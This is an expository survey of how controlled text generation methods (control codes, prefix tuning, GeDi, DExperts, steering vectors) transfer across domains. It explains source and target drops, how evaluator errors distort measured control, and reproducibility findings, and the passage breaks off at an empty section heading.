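# Cross-domain robustness of controlled text generation

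## What controlled text generation is and what counts as a new domain

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, formal wording, the absence of insults or the style of a particular author. The property is called the attribute, and whatever imposes it on the model is called the controller. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap et al., 2021) describes the task as continuing a given opening, the prompt, with text that follows naturally from it and has the desired attribute. A controller can therefore fail by missing the attribute or by straying from the subject of the prompt.

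Most controllers learn the attribute from example texts of a particular kind. Suppose a railway company wants cheerful emails. It builds a controller for positive sentiment from film reviews, which are plentiful and come with ratings, and then asks for a positive email about a new timetable. A good email tells passengers that the early train now runs on Sundays and sounds glad about it. A bad one might sound flat, or it might praise a film's cast instead of the train service. Film reviews are the source domain, the kind of text the controller learned from, and passenger emails are the target domain.

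Training-domain leakage occurs when controlled text takes on the subject or format of the source domain along with the attribute. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on film reviews labelled by sentiment. The model controlled the sentiment of film reviews well, but it tended to turn prompts on other subjects into film reviews. In *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave a positive-sentiment controller the prompt "The last time", and it continued "I saw this film was as a kid".

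### How the controllers work

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) groups the methods by the point at which control is applied: training a model from scratch, fine-tuning an existing one, changing the probabilities of the next word, prompting, and hybrids of these. Steering vectors, which change a model's internal state while it generates text, are another family. These differences matter for robustness because the source domain influences the text in a different way under each method.

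Control codes are labels that a model sees during training and that a user can later add to a prompt. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a code at the start of every sequence, so that the model learned the probability of a text given its code. Most of the codes name a domain. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the code for horror stories, and wrote a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the code for reviews. Such a code sets style and subject together. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on texts that have the desired attribute, also risks changing both, because the model moves towards everything those texts have in common.

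*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) puts a short run of trained vectors in front of the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model attends to these vectors as if they were words, though they match no real words. They have about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Li and Liang tested the method on turning data tables into sentences and on summarising articles. On topics absent from the training data, it did better than fine-tuning the whole model. A small controller may absorb less of its source domain, but this isn't guaranteed, since the controller that wrote about a film after "The last time" was also a trained prefix.

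A classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute, can control the writing from outside. It may act at every step, by reweighting the candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, give the usual formula, which comes from Bayes' rule:

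$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c) \;\propto\; P(y_i \mid y_{<i})\; P(c \mid y_{\le i})$$

Here $c$ is the attribute, $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $y_i$ is the next token. The language model supplies the first factor on the right and the classifier supplies the second, so a token that suits the sentence but conflicts with the attribute becomes less likely. Alternatively, the language model generates several complete texts, and the filter keeps one that the classifier accepts.

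Liu and colleagues use two contrasting models instead. They fine-tune one small model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with its opposite. While the main model writes, they combine the three:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ contains the main model's scores for each possible next token, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the scores from the expert and the anti-expert, $\alpha$ sets the strength of control, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. For sentiment, the expert and anti-expert each learned from about 4,000 film reviews. Both give film vocabulary high probability, so the subtraction removes much of it. Krause and colleagues get a similar effect by contrasting two control codes in a single model. For example, their film-review model favours the word "cinematic" under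 both the positive and the negative code, so the contrast cancels it. But subtraction removes only what the two sides share. If most of the positive reviews were about comedies and most of the negative ones about horror films, the difference would still favour comedy vocabulary.

Steering vectors apply the same idea inside the model. As a language model reads or writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, collect the activations for responses that show a trait $k$ and for responses that lack it, average each set, and subtract:

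$$v_k^{(l)} = \bar{h}_k^{(l)} - \bar{h}_{\setminus k}^{(l)}$$

The superscript $l$ marks the layer. During writing they add the result to the activation $h_t^{(l)}$ of each token:

$$\tilde{h}_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} + \alpha\, v_k^{(l)}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The text doesn't change if $\alpha$ is too small and becomes incoherent if it is too large. So Subbiah and colleagues searched for the layer and strength that best expressed each trait while keeping a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

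An uneven set of examples can make such a vector less effective, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built one set of examples with its natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. They computed vectors with a variant of the formula above that compares a concept's average with the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed sets, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that ends at 2. The skewed vector also pointed largely along the topic's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 would mean the same direction. Removing the topic's direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. Ordinary data would rarely be so lopsided, but the experiment shows that the vector had absorbed the topic along with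 the concept and that this caused the drop in score.

Plain prompting means telling the model what to do, such as to write a cheerful email about the timetable. An instruction has no training texts of its own, so it has no source domain unless the prompt includes examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two model sizes. No method that acts on the activations produced a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more harm to the rest of the model's behaviour.

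Xenos and colleagues report more mixed results. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting beat their steering method on the AxBench concepts, 1.03 to 0.84, but lost to it on personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. They used a short stock instruction as their prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues had a language model write a separate prompt for each concept. Steering's lead in those three areas may therefore be partly due to a weak prompt.

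### Attribute and cue

A controller trained on examples learns whatever distinguishes text with the attribute from text without it, and some of those differences may be accidental. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. On an internet forum, toxic posts may contain grammatical errors while civil posts are mostly correct, so a classifier trained on that forum can do well there by looking for errors. If the same classifier is then used to filter a language model that writes flawless grammar, it will accept toxic text because the text contains no errors.

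Grammatical errors in this case are a domain-specific cue, a feature that correlates with the attribute in the source domain but isn't part of it. Film vocabulary in a collection of reviews is different because it appears in positive and negative reviews alike. A classifier can't use it to predict sentiment, but a model fine-tuned on the positive reviews will still learn to write about films. Contrasting two sets of examples works fairly well against shared vocabulary like this, but it doesn't remove a cue, because a cue is by definition unevenly distributed between the sets.

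Spelling and grammar are clearly not part of toxicity, but it is harder to say what is part of a style. If an author writes short sentences about the sea, the short sentences surely belong to the style, though readers could disagree about whether the subject does.

### Three meanings of "domain"

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* that "domain" has no clear and consistent definition. It usually means a coherent body of text, which may differ from others in topic, style, genre, syntax, register or medium. They formally define a domain as a joint probability distribution over texts and labels, so any change in that distribution creates a new domain. Zheng and colleagues restrict this further by assuming that the true relation between a text and its attribute is the same everywhere and only the mix of texts differs. Both definitions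 are broad, and experiments on controlled generation use "new domain" in at least three ways.

A new domain often means another corpus or subject for the same task. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment models on film reviews and tested them on prompts from general web text. Krause and colleagues moved from film reviews to the openings of book chapters. Yang and colleagues define domains by language, separating English prompts from Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones.

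Subbiah and colleagues change the task and the format. They derive their vectors from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" and apply them to summaries of documents and to emails based on documents. The timetable email also changes the task and format, as well as the subject. An email has a recipient and a purpose in a way that a review does not, so a controller could work well on text about trains and still perform poorly because of the format.

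The mildest version of a new domain changes only the first few words of the text. In one experiment, Li and colleagues control the sentiment, cuisine and tense of restaurant reviews. Their "identical-domain" test uses 15 openings, such as "Once upon a time" and "The chicken". The "cross-domain" test keeps these and adds 20 more, such as "In summary" and "This essay discusses", so 15 of its 35 openings are not new. The controller should still produce a restaurant review whatever the opening. Asked for a positive review of American food after "The year is 1910", one of the original 15 openings, a system in their comparison described a restaurant visit at which "the steak was great". That is a reasonable answer for this test, but for the railway company it would be training-domain leakage. The paper also has an "out-of-domain" test, for toxicity, which involves a very different change despite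 the similar label, because its prompts come from another corpus, a collection made for creative writing.

Zheng and colleagues take the third meaning to its limit. They treat every prompt as defining its own distribution of possible texts, so each new prompt is a new domain, though often one similar to a domain already seen. This is a sensible way to think about a chatbot, whose users may ask anything. It also means that a claim of "cross-domain" control is not very informative unless we know how far the target domain is from the source.

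### Why control weakens in a new domain

Suppose that 90% of the controlled film reviews come out positive but only 60% of the controlled emails do. This gap could arise in three ways, and any experiment of this kind needs to determine which one is responsible. The most obvious is that the controller learned a cue that accompanies praise in film reviews, perhaps superlatives about performances, but would not fit in an email about trains. Without that cue, the controller has little effect.

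The attribute may be hard to express in the target domain. It is difficult to make a timetable notice joyful, and a controller built from cheerful timetable notices might also reach only 60%. Subbiah and colleagues similarly suggest that summarising is an impersonal task and that it may be unnatural for a model to inject a particular style into it. To test this explanation, the transferred controller can be compared with a native controller, which is one of the same type built from target-domain data. Calderon and colleagues found, over more than 14,000 domain shifts in language tasks, that a large fall from the source-domain score (the source drop) often reflects a harder target domain, so they also measure the shortfall against a native model (the target drop).

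Alternatively, the evaluator may have failed. The usual measure is control effectiveness, the share of outputs that an evaluator judges to have the intended attribute. The evaluator is commonly another classifier, trained on its own source domain. Lorandi and Belz warn that different sentiment classifiers can give very different scores to the same system, and they average three. Two were trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, and the third on Yelp reviews. Averaging should reduce the effect of any one classifier's errors, but it does less about a bias that all three could have learned from reviews. None of them was trained on emails.

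Using a language model as the judge avoids that problem but can introduce others. Subbiah and colleagues used one model to score the traits in short answers from 0 to 100, and another to score them in summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The change of judge could explain some of the gap between the two settings, and they describe their results as highly dependent on both task and judge.

An evaluator can also miss a failure. In Li and colleagues' sentiment experiments, the classifier that guides the controller's training was trained on SST-5 and the evaluator on SST-2, two versions of the same film-review collection. If both relied on the same cue, the controller would produce it and the score would stay high. The evaluator can miss leakage too, since a glowing film review sent to rail passengers still counts as positive text. Krause and colleagues guarded against this by also asking human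 raters how much the output resembled a book and whether it resembled a film or product review.

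## How the loss of control across domains is measured

The most complete way to measure a loss of control is to build a controller for each domain and try every controller in every domain. The results form a table with a row for each source domain and a column for each target domain. With invented figures for positive sentiment, a small table of this kind might look like this:

| Controller built on | Tested on film reviews | Tested on product reviews |
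|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 74% |
| Product reviews | 88% | 78% |
| No controller | 50% | 50% |

The film-review controller reaches 92% on film reviews and 74% on product reviews. The difference along its row, 18 points, is its source drop. The native controller for product reviews reaches 78%, so the difference down that column, 4 points, is the target drop. Calderon and colleagues write these as

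$$SD = SS - ST, \qquad TD = TT - ST$$

where $SS$ is the score of the source-domain model at home, $TT$ is the score of the native model in the target domain, and $ST$ is the score of the imported model in the target domain. It follows that

$$SD = TD + (SS - TT)$$

The term in brackets compares two models, each tested in the domain it was built on, so it does not include any effect of the transfer. In the example it is 92 − 78 = 14 points. A controller built on product reviews would therefore also have lost 14 of the 18 points that the film-review controller loses. The other 4 are due to the transfer.

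In the other direction, the product-review controller scores 88% on film reviews, 10 points higher than on product reviews, so its source drop is −10. The native film-review controller scores 92%, so the target drop is again 4 points, a loss that the source drop alone would hide. Averaged over both directions, the source drop and the target drop are each 4 points. The two averages always agree in a complete table, because each native score is then used equally often as the source baseline and as the target baseline. They differ when a study tests a single shift or picks its target domains for their difficulty.

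Each drop can be positive or negative, which gives four cases. Calderon and colleagues call a shift "classic" if both drops are positive, "observed" if only the source drop is, "unobserved" if only the target drop is, and "no challenge" if neither is. In their example of an observed shift, a model scores 90 in its source domain and 75 in a new domain, where a model trained on that domain scores only 70. The first model loses 15 points but is still the better choice for the new domain. Something similar could happen with the railway company's emails. If old timetable notices contain hardly any cheerful sentences, a controller built on them may learn less about cheerfulness than one built on film reviews.

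### When the target domain is simply harder

Calderon and colleagues assembled seven language tasks, with five or six domains each, to find out how often a drop in performance reflects the domain and how often it reflects the model. The sentiment task, for example, combined Amazon reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games and software with reviews of airlines. Within a task, every domain had the same amount of labelled data, so each could serve as source or target. They tested 21 models, fine-tuning some on the source domain and giving others only a few examples from it in the prompt.

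In most tasks, the source drop closely followed the difference in difficulty, the bracketed term above. For fine-tuned models, this difference explained 96% of the variation in source drop in question generation, 95% in summarisation and 83% in judging whether one sentence follows from another. It explained at most 60% of the variation in target drop in any of the seven tasks, and usually far less. The imported model's score also tended to rise and fall with the native model's score in the same domain, and had little relation to its own score in its source domain. These results are evidence that a large source drop often reflects a harder domain. Calderon and colleagues add that studies using deliberately difficult test sets usually report only the source drop, which makes models look more fragile than they are.

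This result is partly arithmetic. The source drop is the sum of the target drop and the difference in difficulty, so it must follow that difference closely wherever target drops are small and similar. The experiments showed that target drops were small in most of these tasks. For fine-tuned models doing question generation, target drops had a standard deviation of 0.46 points, compared with 2.29 for source drops.

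Sentiment analysis, the task closest to the most common kind of controlled generation, was an exception. The difference in difficulty explained only 34% of the variation in source drop for fine-tuned models. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, which asks for the opinion on each feature of a product or service, it explained 27%. RoBERTa, a large fine-tuned model, failed to transfer in that task, with its average score falling from 73 in its source domain to 49 in other domains. The study didn't test any controllers, and its generation tasks compared a summary, title or question with a reference text without checking whether the output had a chosen attribute. Even so, a source drop in controlled generation can't be interpreted without a native score, because the drop may come from a harder target domain or from a failure to transfer.

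Native scores are rarely available outside research. Measuring the target drop requires a controller trained on target-domain data, and a company with enough of that data would have little reason to use a controller from another domain. In practice, companies therefore see only the source drop. Researchers who train a native controller for comparison must use the same method and a similar amount of data, since a poorly trained native controller makes any transferred one look good.

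### The ratio to the native controller

A target drop of 4 points is minor if the native controller reaches 78%, and serious if it reaches 8%. Dividing the transferred controller's score by the native controller's accounts for this difference. The ratio to the native controller is 74/78, or 0.95, in the first case and 4/8, or 0.50, in the second.

But the uncontrolled model already writes positive text half the time, and neither controller deserves credit for that half. Subtracting this baseline, $E_0$, from both scores gives

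$$R = \frac{E_{\text{imported}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0} = \frac{74 - 50}{78 - 50} = 0.86$$

The imported controller thus achieves 86% of the native controller's effect. The correction can make a much larger difference. If most product reviewers were pleased, and the uncontrolled model therefore wrote positive product reviews 70% of the time, the plain ratio would still be 0.95 but the corrected ratio would fall to 4/8, or 0.50.

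The baseline has to be measured in the target domain, because it varies with the prompts. A 50% baseline is realistic for one well-known experiment only because Liu and colleagues chose the prompts to produce it. They had GPT-2 Large, without any control, continue each web-text prompt 25 times, and kept as "neutral" the prompts that led to 12 or 13 positive continuations. On these, GPT-2 wrote positive text 50.02% of the time. Prompts from ordinary emails or reviews would rarely give such an even split.

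The corrected ratio is unstable when the native controller barely improves on the uncontrolled model, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in any of the three scores can change the ratio a lot. Even the simple target drop needs a large sample. With 200 outputs from each controller, the 4-point difference between 74% and 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 3,500 outputs from each.

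The effect of a steering vector depends on the chosen steering strength, so some experiments compare how steeply the attribute rises with strength instead of comparing single scores.

### How an evaluator can invent a drop

All of these measures take the evaluator's verdicts as given. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out what happens to a score if the evaluator makes mistakes. Their subject is language models that judge whether answers are correct, but the algebra applies to any yes-or-no evaluator. Let $\theta$ be the true share of outputs with the attribute. Let $q_1$ be the evaluator's sensitivity, the share of outputs with the attribute that it accepts, and let $q_0$ be its specificity, the share of outputs without the attribute that it rejects. The expected score is then

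$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

Suppose that 80% of outputs have the requested attribute in both the source and the target domain, so control is equally good in both. In the source domain, the evaluator accepts 95% of the outputs that have the attribute and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 76 of the 80 that have the attribute and 1 of the 20 that don't, so measured control is 77%. In the target domain, where the vocabulary is less familiar to the evaluator, it accepts 80% of the outputs that have the attribute and 20% of those that don't. It then accepts 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, so measured control is 68%. The 9-point drop comes entirely from the evaluator's errors.

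Evaluator errors can also hide a real loss of control. Suppose true control fell from 80% in the source domain to 60% in the target domain, where the evaluator correctly accepted 95% of successful outputs but wrongly accepted 40% of failures. It would report 57 + 16 = 73% control in the target domain. Compared with a measured 77% in the source domain, the drop would appear to be 4 points instead of 20.

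Changes of this size in an evaluator are plausible. In the sentiment task of Calderon and colleagues, the large RoBERTa classifier lost 3 points on average when it moved to another domain, and in the worst case fell almost 20 points behind the native classifier. GPT-4, prompted with four examples from the source domain, never fell more than 2 points behind GPT-4 with examples from the target domain, but its accuracy still differed by up to 11 points between domains. A harder domain excuses a drop in a controller's performance but not in an evaluator's, because an evaluator that makes more mistakes on harder text will show a false loss of control even if its target drop is small.

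If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With the target-domain figures this gives (0.68 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.80, the true value. To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, people must label a sample of outputs that the evaluator has also judged. Lee and colleagues show by simulation that the corrected estimate stays accurate when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test data, where several rival corrections fail. They describe this as robustness to distribution shift, but it holds only if the evaluator's error rates, given the true answer, are the same on both sets, and a change of domain is likely to alter those rates. Applying the source-domain error rates to the target-domain score of 68% gives (0.68 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.70. The corrected scores would then show a 10-point drop, compared with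 9 points in the raw scores and a true drop of zero. Each domain therefore needs its own labelled sample.

Correcting for an evaluator's errors can require many labelled examples. For an evaluator with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 are needed to bring the confidence interval below 10 points. They also tried the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction brought the bias close to zero for all six models, but the intervals were between 18 and 27 points wide, so a source drop of 18 points could go undetected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable, and the interval can widen sharply, when the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is small. This happens with weak evaluators, which most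 need correcting.

These errors affect the target drop less. The same evaluator scores the native and imported controllers in the same domain, so the constant term $1 - q_0$ cancels when the scores are subtracted. The measured drop is therefore the true target drop multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. With the weaker evaluator above, a true drop of 10 points would appear as 6. The evaluator's errors shrink the drop but can't create one. The multiplier also cancels in the corrected ratio $R$, so $R$ equals the true ratio, apart from sampling error.

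This protection depends on the evaluator making the same errors on the native controller's text, the imported controller's text and the uncontrolled text. It could fail if the imported controller puts film vocabulary into product reviews and a film-trained evaluator counts words such as "gripping" as praise. It does not help with source drops measured by different judges, as in Subbiah and colleagues' comparison of short answers with summaries and emails.

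### One set of systems under several evaluators

The 2026 comparison by Lorandi and Belz shows how much scores change when the evaluation changes. Before it, almost every paper used its own test. For sentiment control, one group scored continuations of book text with a classifier trained on film-review sentences, another used 35 short openings and a classifier trained on longer film reviews, and a third used web text and a different classifier. Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems on four common sets of prompts: those 35 openings, which come from the evaluation of an early system called PPLM, 5,000 neutral web-text prompts, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. They repeated each run with three random seeds, and for sentiment and topic they averaged the results of three classifiers. Most of the systems came from a literature search in September 2023, and none is newer than that year. Many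 run on GPT-2, and the two prompted models are Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The scores are therefore useful for studying evaluation but provide little evidence of how well current models can be controlled.

The choice of classifier alone could change a system's score by more than 16 points. GeDi, Krause and colleagues' system that contrasts two control codes, scored 97.6% for sentiment control with one classifier, 95% with another and 81% with the third. Prior CTG, which controls text through trained prefixes, scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three. Averaging the three scores ranked Prior CTG first and GeDi third, while a majority vote of the classifiers on each text ranked GeDi first and Prior CTG third.

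The third classifier's errors explain part of GeDi's gap. When Lorandi and Belz also tested the classifiers on labelled Yelp reviews, it missed 27% of the positive reviews but was almost always right when it did call a review positive. A classifier with these errors gives too low a score to any system that succeeds at writing positive text. It was the only one of the three trained on Yelp reviews, yet it had the lowest accuracy on them. However, its errors on Yelp don't match its errors on generated text exactly. At the Yelp error rates even a perfect system would score about 86%, but the classifier gave Prior CTG 92.3%. The error rates differ from one system's text to another's, and the correction formula stops working when they do.

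The three topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news articles and had accuracies between 93.8% and 94.8% on labelled articles from it. On text generated by PPLM, however, their topic-control scores were 65.9%, 68.6% and 81.9%. An evaluator's accuracy in its own domain is thus weak evidence of its accuracy on a controller's output.

Scores also depended on the prompts and were usually higher on the 35 openings. PPLM reached 82.2% sentiment control on these openings, which were designed for its evaluation, and 73.8% over all four sets. On topic, CAT-PAW, a related system that varies the strength of control from word to word, scored 76.5% on the openings and 62% overall. Prior CTG's sentiment scores were nearly the same, at 91.6% and 92.6%. The overall score weights each set by its size, so the web-text prompts make up 69% of it and the 35 openings less than 1%.

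The effect of prompts on keyword control can be measured without a trained evaluator, because the test only checks whether the required words appear. Llama 2 included at least one of them in 89.8% of its texts when given only an instruction, and in 62.5% when the prompt also contained two worked examples. Lorandi and Belz trace the drop to the captions and story openings, where control collapsed. The loss is real, whatever its cause, because a string search is no less accurate when the subject changes.

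For six of the twelve systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers on the same set of prompts. That gave eight pairs of scores:

| System and attribute | Prompts | Original paper | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 35 openings | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 35 openings | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 35 openings | 80.1% | 64.9% |
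| PPLM, sentiment | 35 openings | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| DExperts, sentiment | Web text | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | Web text | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 35 openings | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 35 openings | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five scores fell and three rose. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and it is not statistically significant. On its face, this means a published score is a poor predictor of the same system's score elsewhere.

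DExperts, Liu and colleagues' system, has by far the largest fall in the table, from 95.4% to 50.5%. Its expert and anti-expert learned from film reviews, but both figures come from web-text prompts, so the fall doesn't measure a loss of control from a change of domain. The 95.4% is the average success rate from two results in the 2021 paper, in which 94.46% of outputs were positive when the system aimed for positive text, and 3.77% were positive when it aimed for negative text.

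Each system had to write one positive and one negative text for every prompt. A system that ignores the request will therefore score 50%, whatever it writes and however biased the classifier is, because any text counted as wrong under one request would be counted as right under the other. DExperts scored 50.5%, 50.3% and 50.4% on the three classifiers, which had disagreed so much about GeDi. The appendix of the 2026 paper points to a likely reason: it lists the strength of control, $\alpha$, as 0.0, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. When $\alpha$ is zero, the expert and the anti-expert drop out of the formula and only plain GPT-2 remains. The control was almost certainly switched off, so the score is not evidence of how DExperts handles new domains.

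Without this row, the correlation over the remaining seven pairs rises from 0.31 to about 0.74. Seven pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and differences of 13 to 27 points remain for BOLT and CAT-PAW. Still, the published scores look considerably more informative without a system that probably wasn't running as intended.

An earlier rerun supports the view that the set-up of the evaluation causes much of the disagreement. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, reran the evaluation of Prior CTG and a sister system, Multi CTG, with the original code, models and classifiers. With an option that also pushes the text away from the opposite attribute, Prior CTG's sentiment score was 99.7% in the original and 99.3% in the rerun. All 31 comparisons between pairs of systems came out in the same order as before.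 However, the original paper named Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, as the evaluator for toxicity, while the code contained a different classifier. In 2026, with three classifiers instead of one, the same option switched on and the same 35 openings, Prior CTG's sentiment score was 91.6%, so a difference of almost 8 points can arise without any change of domain.

Multi CTG did much worse in 2026 than in 2024, in a pattern similar to that of DExperts. The task was to control sentiment and topic together, with two possible sentiments and four possible topics. Multi CTG got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9% and both 12.5%, almost exactly what guessing would give. In the 2024 rerun, which also controlled toxicity, it scored 84.9% on sentiment and 84.5% on topic. A fault in the run that broke the link between outputs and requests is a likelier explanation than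 a total loss of control, because a controller that partly fails in a new domain usually does better than chance on something. A total loss is still conceivable, since the 2026 figures cover mostly web text and stories.

Two checks would catch most cases in which a controller that never worked appears to lose control in a new domain. The first is to report the uncontrolled model's score alongside the controller's, because if the two match, the controller may not have acted at all. The second is to run the controller once in its source domain, because if it fails there, its failure in another domain doesn't show a loss of control.

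### Human ratings of steered text

Lorandi and Belz relied entirely on automatic evaluators. To compare such scores with what readers notice, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. They computed steering vectors for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise from Reddit comments. They then added the vectors, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as it responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt, scoring every text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. A separate classifier scored the emotions from 0 to 1.

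The readers noticed the steering for five of the six emotions. At the highest strength, the average rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80 and the rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86, while the rating for surprise barely changed. The correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy and 0.758 for anger, but only 0.157 for surprise. Diallo and colleagues conclude from the average correlation of 0.776 that automatic scoring can stand in for human judgement.

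That conclusion is too strong for the data. Each correlation is computed from eight points, one per steering strength, each averaged over all prompts and raters. Two measures that both increase with steering strength will correlate highly even if they differ on individual texts or in the size of the effect. The abstract also describes the correlations as agreement about quality, but the ratings are of emotional intensity.

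The two sets of scores differed in size in ways that would distort a comparison between domains. For disgust, fear and joy, the classifier's score approached its maximum of 1 at high strengths, while no average human rating exceeded 5 out of 7. A score at its maximum can't show any further difference between two controllers or two domains. For joy, readers already gave the unsteered text 2.57, but the classifier put it close to zero. The classifier's score would therefore count joy that the model expressed anyway as an effect of the vector, and subtracting the classifier's own baseline wouldn't remove the error.

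A classifier can miss an effect that readers perceive, as it did with anger. Readers' ratings of anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to more than 0.5. Judged by the classifier alone, the vector would seem to have produced disgust rather than anger. Readers perceived both, along with some sadness. They also perceived unintended emotions when the target was disgust or fear, whereas the classifier's scores for unintended emotions mostly stayed level or fell.

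Strong steering also made the text harder to understand. For most emotions, readers' ratings of comprehensibility stayed steady up to a strength of about 0.15 or 0.2 and then declined, and the language model's own ratings began to fall at about the same strength. A controller that needs more strength in a new domain may therefore match its old control score only by producing worse text, so comparisons of control scores should also compare text quality.

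Checking an evaluator against human ratings in a new domain would take several readers for each text, because individual readers disagree. Diallo and colleagues measured the consistency of ratings with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For the five emotions that could be steered, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single rater and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten raters. The labelling would also have to be repeated for every domain in the table.

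## Sentiment control trained on film reviews and applied to other text

Between 2019 and 2023, sentiment was the usual test of controlled generation, and film reviews were the usual training data. GPT-2 and similar models followed instructions poorly, so researchers built external controllers to steer them, often as they generated each word. CTRL (2019) used control codes. PPLM followed, using a small classifier to adjust the model's activations at every step. GeDi appeared in 2020, DExperts and Attribute Alignment in 2021, and focused prefix tuning in 2023. These last four try to isolate sentiment by contrasting two predictions. The choice of predictions differs between methods and affects how much film language remains in the text.

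### How GeDi weights each word

GeDi generates text with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and steers the output with a smaller GPT-2 (345 million parameters). Krause and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on film reviews, each prefixed with a code for its sentiment, so it is a class-conditional language model like CTRL.

At each step, the main model gives every candidate word a probability. The guide processes the same text twice, once under the wanted label $c$ and once under the opposite label $\bar c$. This gives two more probabilities for each candidate. Bayes' rule turns them into the probability that the text has the wanted label if it continues with that word:

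$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\bar c\}} P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability by this result, raised to a power $\omega$ that sets the strength of control:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

An ordinary classifier would have to process the text again for each candidate next token, and GPT-2 has tens of thousands of candidates. GeDi's guide model scores them all in two passes. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

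Suppose that the railway company's email has reached its twentieth token with the words "the new Sunday train is", and that the text so far is neutral. With invented probabilities, two candidates might compare like this:

| | "helpful" | "cinematic" |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Guide, positive label | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| Guide, negative label | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Probability of the positive label | 0.012/0.015 = 0.80 | 0.050/0.100 = 0.50 |
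| Main model × probability of the label | 0.024 | 0.0005 |

If the guide generated the email alone, "cinematic" would be about four times as likely as "helpful". But under GeDi, "helpful" is 48 times as likely as "cinematic", up from 30 times without control.

In practice, Krause and colleagues raise each product in the formula to the power $\alpha/t$, where $t$ is the number of tokens so far and $\alpha$ is a learned scale, because this worked better for texts of varying length. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the positive label for "helpful" at the twentieth token is only 0.517. They set $\omega$ to 30, which turns that small excess over 0.5 into a factor of about 2.8. They also discard many candidates that fit the label badly.

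### Which features cancel

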